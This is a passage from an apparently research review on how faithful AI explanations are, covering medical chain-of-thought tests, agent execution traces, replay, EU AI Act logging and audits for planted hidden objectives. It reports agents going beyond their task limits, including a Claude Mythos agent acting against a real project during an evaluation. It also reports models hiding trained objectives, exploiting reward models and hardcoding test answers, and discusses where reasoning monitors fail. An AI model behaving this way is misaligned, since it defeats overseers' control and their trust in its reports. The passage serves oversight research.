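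Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by a shortcut and then add plausible medical reasons. A model might recognise a familiar kind of case at once and cite symptoms it never needed. But unstable answers could produce the same pattern. Wrong answers are more likely to be guesses, and a model that is close to guessing may change its answer when asked the same question again. The test would count that change as proof that the deleted concept mattered.

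When the study's researchers repeated each question ten times, OpenBioLLM-8B, a small biomedical model, departed from its usual answer about 27% of the time. Deleting a concept changed its answer 28% of the time, so chance could account for the whole effect if the deletion test used similar settings. Chance could not account for the whole effect in Google's MedGemma-27B, which departed from its usual answer about 4% of the time but changed its answer after 23% of deletions. Subtracting how often a model's answer changes when nothing is deleted would give a fairer score.

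One worked example adds to the doubt. GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome as one of the concepts for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the test counted it as a real cause of the answer. But the syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

The same study found that pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. When a single model answered the same question again, the concepts it cited overlapped by only about 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how they choose and name concepts on a given run, rather than from reaching the same answer for unrelated reasons. Even so, a second model's agreement with an answer is weak support for the first model's explanation.

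### Editing the medical question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They collected about 364,000 responses from 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions, and they altered the written reasoning in 17 ways and the question in 13. In one case, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

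The main result comes from 10,615 edits that changed a patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition, or negated a finding, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever". For 11 open models, the researchers recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
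| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer did not change. The researchers had detected mentions by matching words, which could miss a paraphrase. When they also had a language model judge the meaning, the figure was slightly higher, at 74.3%. It ranged from 25.6% to 95.9% across models. Meditron-7B, a medical model that got only 24% of the questions right, had the lowest figure. Its answers often changed after an edit, but its reasoning rarely mentioned the edit.

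Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues shortened the reasoning by half, deleted steps, altered numbers, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then let the model continue. Across all 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. When nine of the models answered without writing any reasoning, the typical model was just as accurate, and Llama-3.1-8B was 12.1 percentage points more accurate.

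Two doctors then reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. For nearly all these cases, the only possible fault behind the 72.9% figure is therefore that the reasoning left out the new detail. Xu and colleagues argue that faithful reasoning should reflect a clinical change even when the answer stays the same. That is convincing for the mountain sickness question, where the model reasoned about a different illness from the one in the question. It is less convincing for a patient's age when age makes no difference to the case, since a good doctor might not mention it either. The 72.9% would be easier to interpret beside the share of original explanations that had mentioned the detail before the edit.

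The cases where the answer changed are better evidence of unfaithfulness. They make up 19.5% of all cases, and the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only about 15% of them (2.9% of all cases). Something in the edit had changed the answer, and the explanation usually left it out, as with the planted hints. Two weak or erratic models accounted for a large part of these cases, though.

The doctors examined 75 changed answers, and both judged that the same 10 could have hurt a patient. In one of these, a patient who appeared to have sepsis was reclassified as non-urgent after the researchers altered the patient's age or sex.

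The tests on the reasoning itself also have weaknesses. The question was still in the model's input, so the model could solve the problem again and ignore the damaged text. Some of the damage was mild, and an irrelevant sentence or one altered number may not matter to a diagnosis. Accuracy can also stay level while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean only that the text does not drive the final answer. They do not claim that it misdescribes how the model reached that answer.

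The open models were also small, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The three commercial models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind current models. The researchers had saved only the commercial models' answers, so the 72.9% figure does not include them. Damaging these models' reasoning changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The use of exam questions may be the greatest limitation, because these models could answer them equally well without writing out their reasoning. They may have seen the published questions in training. When Xu and colleagues reordered the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. This is consistent with the model having learned the positions of the right answers, but it could also have a general bias towards certain positions.

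Unlike exam questions, patient records arrive in pieces and sometimes contradict each other. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call faithfulness the least developed part of the field. They identified one clinical study that tested for causes by removing parts of the input or reasoning, and it used multiple-choice questions. They also cite evidence that a leading model's exam results only weakly predict its performance on real cases. The medical tests therefore give good reason to distrust a model's explanation of an exam answer, but they cannot show how faithful its reasoning would be over a three-day stay in intensive care.

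### Tasks that require written steps

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these tests used tasks on which the model had little need to write out its reasoning. If a problem has more steps than the network can handle internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Deleting or corrupting those results should then change the answer, and anyone reading them would see part of the actual computation.

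Some of the evidence fits this argument. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer more often on harder questions. For one model, MiniMax-M2.5, the rate rose from 3.5% on easy questions to 38.2% on hard ones. But only 23 questions counted as hard. Answers to hard questions are also less stable, which may explain the trend, as with the difference between right and wrong answers.

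Better support comes from tests of whether reasoning helps someone catch bad behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues study how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict what influenced an agent, which steps it took and whether its result has a certain property. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A monitor does not need a complete account of the computation. If an agent writes that it plans to delete the failing tests, that line is enough reason to stop it, even if the rest of the text is inaccurate.

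A model that has to write out the steps of its approach can still omit why it chose that approach. In the fluid example, a model that needed to write every line of the arithmetic could still leave out the colleague's note. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels of necessity and argues that monitoring can fail even on tasks that require written reasoning.

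Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same trend from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The results of a faithfulness test on one model may therefore be of little use for judging its successor, which might do the same task without writing anything down.

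### Stated plans and later actions

Readers can also check an agent's written reasoning by comparing its stated plan with what it does next. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in simulated security tests, AISI found GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. It did this much less often when the instructions stated the limits more explicitly. Recognising the limits therefore did not reliably keep the model within them, though some of the failures may have come from doubt about where the limits were.

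During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, a Claude Mythos agent ruled out one approach because it would cause real harm. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent later acted against a real software project while unsure whether its surroundings were simulated, and continued even after concluding that the project was real.

Anyone who read only the early line would have expected the agent to stop. A monitor that kept reading could have seen the danger, because the agent's later reasoning covered what it was doing and whether it was real. The early line may have accurately described the agent's choice at that moment, which later steps overrode, or it may never have affected the agent's behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to delete that line and rerun the agent many times from the same point, in a setting where it could do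 no harm.

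## Execution traces and reports built from them

An execution trace lists an agent's actions in order, with the results that came back and any reasoning the model wrote. Researchers who want to delete one line of that reasoning and rerun the agent from that point need a record of everything the agent had received and done by then. Most of a trace does not depend on the model's account of itself. If the log contains a call to an allergy database, the software made that call, even if the model never mentioned it.

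### What to record

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines. A doctor asks it to order amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient with pneumonia. The hospital's standing instructions require an allergy check before every order. The agent reads the patient's medication list, looks up a kidney test result, places the order and reports that it has finished. It never opens the allergy record, and the patient is allergic to penicillin.

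Raza, Radwan and colleagues set out what an agent's developer should make visible in *Transparency in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey. They list the agent's goal, its beliefs about the world, its plans, its memory, its tool inputs and outputs, the rules that constrain it, and the outcome. An inquiry into the amoxicillin order would need at least these entries:

| Entry | In the amoxicillin case | What an investigator could not establish without it |
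|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The doctor's request and the standing instructions | Whether anyone had told the agent to check allergies |
| Retrieved evidence | The medication list as it stood at that moment | What the agent had read, if staff have since corrected the list |
| Tool arguments and results | The patient number, drug and dose, and the pharmacy system's reply | Whether the agent looked up the right patient |
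| Memory changes | A note saved during an earlier visit | Where a later statement about the patient came from |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and its tools | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
| Approvals | The pharmacist who accepted the order, and what the screen displayed | Who could have stopped the order, and with what information |

Raza and colleagues also propose storing a hash of each piece of evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can prove that a stored medication list is the one the agent read, but the list cannot be recovered from the hash if nobody saved it.

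Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning, intermediate states or messages between agents. Memory is a particular gap, because existing tools rarely show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

### Replay

An investigator can use a good trace to rerun the decision. Replay software sends the recorded request to the same version of the model. Each time the model calls a tool, the software returns the recorded result without contacting the real tool, so replaying a medication order does not send a second one to the pharmacy. If the model acts as it did before, the trace probably contains what the decision depended on. If it acts differently, something may be missing from the log, or the difference may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Fixing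 the random seed, the number that starts those choices, reduces this variation, and the investigator can measure the rest by repeating the replay many times.

The investigator can then change one entry in the trace. Suppose the agent places the amoxicillin order in 94 of 100 replays of its last decision. The investigator adds "penicillin: severe rash" to the recorded medication list, and the agent now places the order in only 3 of 100. The agent usually withholds the order when the allergy is listed, so the fix is to make it open the allergy record. If it had still placed the order in 90 replays, opening the record would not help, and the hospital would need separate software to block the order.

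The trace only contains results for actions the agent took in the original run. If the agent responds to the added allergy by searching for other antibiotics, there is no recorded result for that search, and the investigator needs a simulated hospital to continue. Replay also becomes impossible if the company that supplies the model withdraws the old version.

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend replay as one of the checks to store with a trace. Their "Minimal Explanation Packet", which Raza and colleagues also propose, combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and some test of its reliability. Chaduvula and colleagues report no replay results. Their experiments test a different check, in which a language model reads each trace for faults.

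### Six checks on airline and web tasks

Chaduvula and colleagues used two public sets of tasks. In one, an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service requests by searching for, changing and cancelling bookings. In the other, an agent running GPT-4.1 tried 33 research tasks on the web. GPT-5 then checked every trace against six rubrics, which are written descriptions of good behaviour, and marked each rubric as satisfied or violated. The researchers did not give GPT-5 the outcome of the run, because that information could have led it to find more faults in failed runs.

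The table gives the results for the airline tasks.

| Fault | Failed runs with the fault | Successful runs with the fault | Success rate with the fault | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the task's state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Acted against the user's goal or requirements | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Did not keep to a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
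| Did not notice or recover from an error | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Called a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 56.7% |

The state of an airline task includes the flights the customer holds and the conditions that still apply. An agent would lose track of this state if, for example, it booked a morning flight ten steps after the customer ruled out morning flights. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this as a slow failure, in which early steps look reasonable and small inconsistencies build up until the agent makes a call it cannot undo.

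The samples are small, and the paper's counts do not match its rates. It lists 28 successful and 22 failed airline runs, but all 24 rates in the table fit 31 successes and 19 failures. For example, 52.6% is 10 out of 19, and 19.4% is 6 out of 31, while no whole number out of 22 gives 52.6%.

On those counts, the judge found state-tracking faults in 16 runs, of which 10 failed. A supervisor who stopped every run with this fault would have caught 10 of the 19 failures but also interrupted 6 successful runs. If the fault were unrelated to failure, a gap this large in either direction would still appear by chance about 3% of the time. With six rubrics, the chance that at least one would show such a gap is roughly 15%. The link between state tracking and failure is plausible, but it needs testing on many more runs.

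Even a firm link would not prove that the fault caused the failures, because a request with many conditions is harder both to track and to complete. Replay could help show whether the fault was the cause. A researcher could correct the agent's record of the booking at the step where it went wrong and see whether the run then succeeded.

Incorrect tool calls occurred in 14 of 31 successful runs and 6 of 19 failed runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these calls were mostly minor slips, or that agents making them were attempting more complex operations.

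The web results are even weaker evidence, because only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge found an unsuitable choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither successful one, and the paper treats this fault as decisive. But even if tool choice had no effect on success, there would be about a 29% chance that neither successful run had the fault.

The researchers also trained a simple model to predict from the six rubric scores whether an airline run would succeed, then used SHAP to measure how much each score contributed to the predictions. Acting against the user's goal had the largest average contribution, at 0.473, followed by losing track of the state at 0.422 and incorrect tool calls at 0.415. The other three faults each contributed between 0.09 and 0.12.

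This ranking depends partly on how common each fault is. In a simple additive model, a fault with weight w that occurs in a proportion p of runs has an average SHAP share, ignoring its sign, of

2p(1 − p) × |w|

The judge found goal faults in half the runs, which gives a multiplier of 0.50, and state-tracking faults in 32%, which gives 0.435. If the researchers applied this formula to all 50 runs, the weights behind the two shares were about 0.95 and 0.97. The two faults would then have been almost equally harmful in the model, and goal faults would have come first because they were more common.

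The ranking applies to the whole set of runs, so it cannot show where any one run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution is useful for summaries but that diagnosing a single run requires its trace. Their test put attribution at a disadvantage, though, because six yes-or-no scores contain no information about the order of steps. Methods that score each piece of an agent's record might do better. The rubric scores also come from a model judge, which can miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

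### Comparing actions with evidence

A list of faults does not tell a doctor whether the agent had grounds for what it did. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compare what an agent acted on with what its trace contains. Their method has six steps:

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations, and keeps what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
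2. A language model breaks the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to judge separately.
3. At each step, the model asks whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled. This is the behavioural commitment. The model also looks for evidence that the requirement is met, and it must cite the place in the trace for every answer.
4. Ordinary software checks that each cited entry exists and is of the right kind, and discards any answer that fails. An optional further check tests whether the cited text really supports the requirement.
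5. Fixed rules turn the surviving answers into one label for each requirement at each step.
6. A language model writes an explanation for the user, working only from the finished report.

Evidence is either internal, meaning the agent itself produced it (such as a written thought or the text it sent to a tool), or external, meaning it came back from outside (such as a database record). The two kinds of evidence and the behavioural commitment each get a yes or no, which gives eight possible labels. The last column of the table applies them to the requirement "the patient is not allergic to amoxicillin".

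| Acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | In the amoxicillin case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The allergy record is clear, the agent notes this and places the order |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | The agent writes "no known allergies" without looking and places the order |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The record is clear and the agent places the order without comment |
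| No | No | No | Genuine gap | The agent has not checked and has not placed the order |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent places the order without checking or commenting |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent has written "no known allergies" but then opens the allergy record |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The record is clear, but the agent opens it again |
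| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | The record is clear and the agent has noted this, but it opens the record again |

The first four labels count as concordant, meaning that behaviour and evidence agree, and the last four count as mismatches. The agent in the example read a medication list with no allergy information, then placed the order as if the allergy question were settled. Nothing in the trace supported that, so the label is "ungrounded". A pharmacist who saw this label before approving the order would know to check the patient's allergies.

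The scheme has a serious weakness for this kind of use. If the agent had made up the statement "no known allergies" and written it before placing the order, the label would change to "self grounded", which counts as concordant, but the patient would be in the same danger. For a requirement such as an allergy check, a hospital should accept only external evidence.

The wording of a requirement matters just as much. An agent might open the allergy record, find the penicillin allergy and order amoxicillin anyway. If the requirement is "the patient is not allergic to amoxicillin", the order is labelled "ungrounded", just as it would be if the agent had never looked, because the scheme has no separate category for evidence against a requirement. If the requirement is "the agent has checked for allergies", the record counts as support, and the dangerous order is labelled "externally grounded".

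Some mismatches are harmless, such as when an agent opens a clear allergy record a second time as a precaution. The labels describe how actions relate to evidence, so someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which labels indicate danger.

### Results on 548 traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces they had collected from three kinds of agent. The agents answered questions by searching the web, reading documents and running calculations. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the whole trace and asked it to fill in the same report in one go. They also asked it to write an explanation directly from the trace.

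The step-by-step method produced all 548 reports and all 548 explanations. Direct prompting, with up to 20 attempts at each, failed to produce 14 of the reports and 99 of the explanations. Some of the longest traces exceeded the limit of the free service the researchers used.

The evidence on accuracy comes from a much smaller sample of 32 traces, covering 12 questions. For each trace, a person built the report by hand, and the researchers scored the automatic version against it:

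fidelity = (requirement entries with no errors) / (all requirement entries in the human version)

The score is strict, because a wrong label or a wrong citation makes the whole entry count as an error.

| Agent | Traces | Step-by-step method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls | 12 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Plan-and-act, which plans, acts and then reflects | 12 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
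| TRAIL, from another group's published traces | 8 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

(Direct prompting produced no report for one of the ReAct traces.)

The difference between the methods is too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects how hard the task was for a small model. About three quarters of the directly prompted reports scored zero. A stronger model might do much better when prompted directly.

The TRAIL result matters more for anyone planning to use the method, because more than a third of the entries contained some error. The published TRAIL traces consist mostly of the agent's own reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools. These missing records may explain the lower score, since the method can only connect actions to logged evidence, but the cause is uncertain because there were only eight traces and the results varied widely.

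On the 26 traces with both kinds of written explanation, human raters found the step-by-step version more faithful to the trace 20 times and equally faithful 6 times. They judged 73% of the directly prompted explanations to be reasonably complete but rejected 46% outright as unfaithful, so some explanations covered the main points but still misdescribed what the agent did.

A model used as a judge approved the overall quality of 83% of the directly prompted explanations, while people approved only 22% of the same ones. But when the researchers gave the model the step-by-step report and asked whether an explanation matched it, the model caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful to the trace. A structured report may therefore be useful for checking other explanations, even if nobody reads it directly.

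An explanation can also be faithful to a bad report. Raters found 90% of the explanations built from the directly prompted reports true to their report, but found that only 48% covered everything essential about the run. These ratings don't show whether a reader would catch a bad decision, because the raters did not use the explanations to supervise an agent.

### Actions without reasons

Even a complete and accurate trace doesn't show why the model preferred one action to another. Suppose a different patient has a clear allergy record, and a search of the hospital's drug list returns two suitable drugs, amoxicillin and doxycycline. The agent notes the clear record and orders amoxicillin. The trace contains both options, the evidence and the order, and the allergy requirement is fully grounded. But the agent may have chosen amoxicillin because a guideline recommends it over doxycycline, because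 it came first in the list or because it was more common in the training data. Any reason the agent wrote down could be unfaithful, like any other written reasoning.

An investigator can test some of these possibilities by replay. If reversing the list makes the agent switch to doxycycline, the order mattered. The influence of the training data is much harder to test, because the trace starts long after training ended.

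The behavioural commitment has the same limit. Vineis and colleagues infer it from the next action, so "acts as if the allergy question is settled" describes the order, not a belief inside the model. The model may have wrongly concluded that the patient had no allergy, or its computation may never have involved allergies. Both cases receive the same label, although the first might call for a better record search and the second for a reminder in the agent's instructions.

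### Layered tracing

Some researchers propose combining traces with methods that look inside the model. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu and colleagues explain why collecting the outputs of several methods is not enough. A saliency map scores pixels, attention weights score words, and a log lists actions, so an investigator has no common scale for deciding which component was at fault. Errors also take time to appear. In their example, an agent misreads something at one step, which limits its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and makes the run fail after seven. Explaining only the last action would miss the original misreading.

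*Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, proposes a five-layer framework called ATLIS. The first layer continuously monitors what the agent does. The second examines the model's internal computation, and the third connects that computation to the agent's higher-level reasoning. The fourth analyses how several agents coordinate, and the fifth checks the system against its safety limits and objectives. Monitoring uses few enough resources to run all the time, but a full internal analysis uses many, so staff would run one only after an incident.

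Their example is a system whose referrals to palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness, begin to diverge. The first layer detects the change in behaviour. The next three trace it to how the system weights its memories and to a handoff between components. The fifth checks the safety limits and passes the case to a clinician. Reviewing any single referral would not reveal the problem, because it developed through interactions over time.

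The Vector Institute, the Toronto research centre behind the framework, describes the hospital case on its project page as illustrative. The example therefore shows how ATLIS is meant to work, but it is not evidence that ATLIS has found such a fault in a real hospital.

The second layer will probably be the hardest to provide. Tracing a model's internal features, as Lindsey and colleagues did, usually fails to give satisfying insight. Ordinary logs don't store a model's activations, so an investigator would have to replay the run on the same model with access to its internals. A hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually lacks that access and would depend on the supplier.

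### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this record. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the organisation using the system to monitor its operation.

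The Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. A log of every order with its time and patient number might satisfy an auditor but be useless for replaying a decision, which also requires the retrieved documents and the model version. A hospital that wants to investigate decisions would have to require these records in its contract. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide for operators. That minimum is longer than the 90-day survival period used to train the AI Clinician, but the logs might be deleted before a family brings a legal claim a year later.

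These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
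| Products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards that providers can follow to show they comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The new dates will not move even if the standards are late.

A medication-ordering agent that counts as a high-risk medical device would fall under the 2028 date. If its maker puts it on the market before then, the Act's high-risk rules will generally apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Makers of such agents may replace the underlying language model every few months, so regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change, and they will need a record of which version was running and when.

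## Developers looking for faults

A developer can see from a log that an agent ordered the wrong drug, but then has to form a hypothesis about the cause, test it and repair the system. Explanations may help at each step, but developers can also find faults by behavioural testing, in which they run the system on many cases and look only at what it does. Researchers usually compare the two approaches by planting a fault, so that they know what a developer should find.

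### A hint planted in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to copy the moves of an expert agent in three Atari games. For some networks, they added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move. For the control networks, those pixels had random values, so the networks had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Saliency maps, which show where blurring the screen changes the agent's choice, made the difference clear in all three games.

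The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent of each kind, first without the maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent with the hint | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Seven more students chose correctly with the maps, but 13 of the 31 still did not. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the videos a second time.

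In this case, the hypothesis came from the explanation. A developer could have tested it directly by scrambling the hint pixels, but would have had to suspect those pixels before thinking of the test.

The maps also helped with agents that played badly. Several Ms. Pac-Man agents followed the corridors of the maze and ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. They did not change the reward and retrain the agents, so nobody knows whether that would have fixed the behavior. A survey by Atrey and colleagues includes a similar case, in which another group concluded from its maps that a Breakout agent's value estimates depended on the displayed score. The group suggested training an agent without those pixels but reported no such experiment.

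### Cues that nobody suspects

The Atari researchers knew about the hint because they had planted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the faulty versions, the training images of one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same feature to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class.

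The saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. On images without the tag, they did not show that the network relied on it, so a developer who looked only at those images would have had no warning. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

The maps also highlighted tags that the networks ignored. For hand X-rays with a tag, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps for faulty networks averaged 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Maps for networks that ignored the tag still averaged 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the network used it.

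On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four saliency methods produced only weakly similar maps for faulty and normal networks. The fault had therefore affected the maps somewhat, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But a developer usually has one network and no fault-free copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible misleading cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

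| Explanation | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only people who had these scores and knew about the cues rejected the faulty classifier. The other explanations made people more hesitant, but showing influential training images also lowered the rating that people who did not know about the cues gave a normal classifier, from 4 to 3. Because users have to name the concept first, they can use concept scores only to test a hypothesis they already have.

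### Dangerous doses from the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues (2019), outside critics of the AI Clinician, looked for faults that had not been planted. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?*, they examined the doses the system suggested for individual patients. This requires only the recommendations and the patients' records, not an explanation method. It matters because a system with a high average value, such as the AI Clinician's 84.5, can still give bad advice for some patients.

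The bypass patient's dose also looked wrong without an explanation, but Ji and colleagues found the cause only by tracing the dose to six survivors. This suggests raising the five-case minimum. With a minimum of 30, a dose that made no difference would rarely look best by chance, because all 30 patients would survive only 8% of the time, compared with about 60% for six patients. The higher minimum would also exclude some rarely used doses that really were better.

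The system's developers later took a different approach in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor and colleagues, 2022). They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards in treating sepsis, and counted how often the AI Clinician and the doctors in the records made hazardous choices. The AI Clinician made fewer in three of the four scenarios, and in the fourth the difference was not statistically significant. The developers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous doses and retrained the system. The new version was safer by the same measure, with no loss in estimated performance.

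This is behavioural testing throughout, and unlike the Atari studies it includes a repair that the researchers tested. But it can only find doses that someone has already listed as dangerous, and doctors may have had good reasons, missing from the records, for some of the choices counted against them. Explanations are better suited to finding faults that nobody has listed, such as the reliance on the last fluid dose that Gross found in another sepsis policy.

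### Searching for a planted objective

A language model can have a faulty objective that is rarely visible in a single answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They taught it 52 supposed biases of those systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and it learned to exploit them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

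*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) adds that the search took tens of researcher-hours. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The extra access helped, but the result does not show how much of the benefit came from reading the model's internals and how much from searching the training data.

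A human team cannot repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

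| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that made the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote the openings of many answers for the target | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers from a target whose activations the tool had pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

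The most successful tools used only prompts. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

In one case, an explanation led to a test that exposed a fault. A model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits. When it could also see which internal features were active, it saw several about AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits when it had a helper model that wrote varied answer openings.

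The agent, Haiku 4.5, often failed to use helpful evidence, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the known tests. Its active features concerned the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the fault. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. A stronger agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

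Results for medical models were similarly mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that searched clinical models for planted biases. All three internal tools helped it find racial biases, but changing the activations lowered its success rate on age biases by 0.21. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it by prompting alone (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) warns that this complicates such comparisons, because a tool may appear to extract hidden information from the network when a few more questions would have revealed it.

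In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), internal features helped researchers both form a hypothesis about a fault and repair it. One planted objective was to promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse, and the text that most strongly activated the relevant features named the product. For each of three planted objectives, the unwanted behaviour appeared in every test before the researchers suppressed the relevant features and in none afterwards. But they found those features by comparing text that expressed the objective with text that did not, which a developer could not do without already knowing the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that a behaviour planted through narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops naturally.

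### Faults that nobody planted

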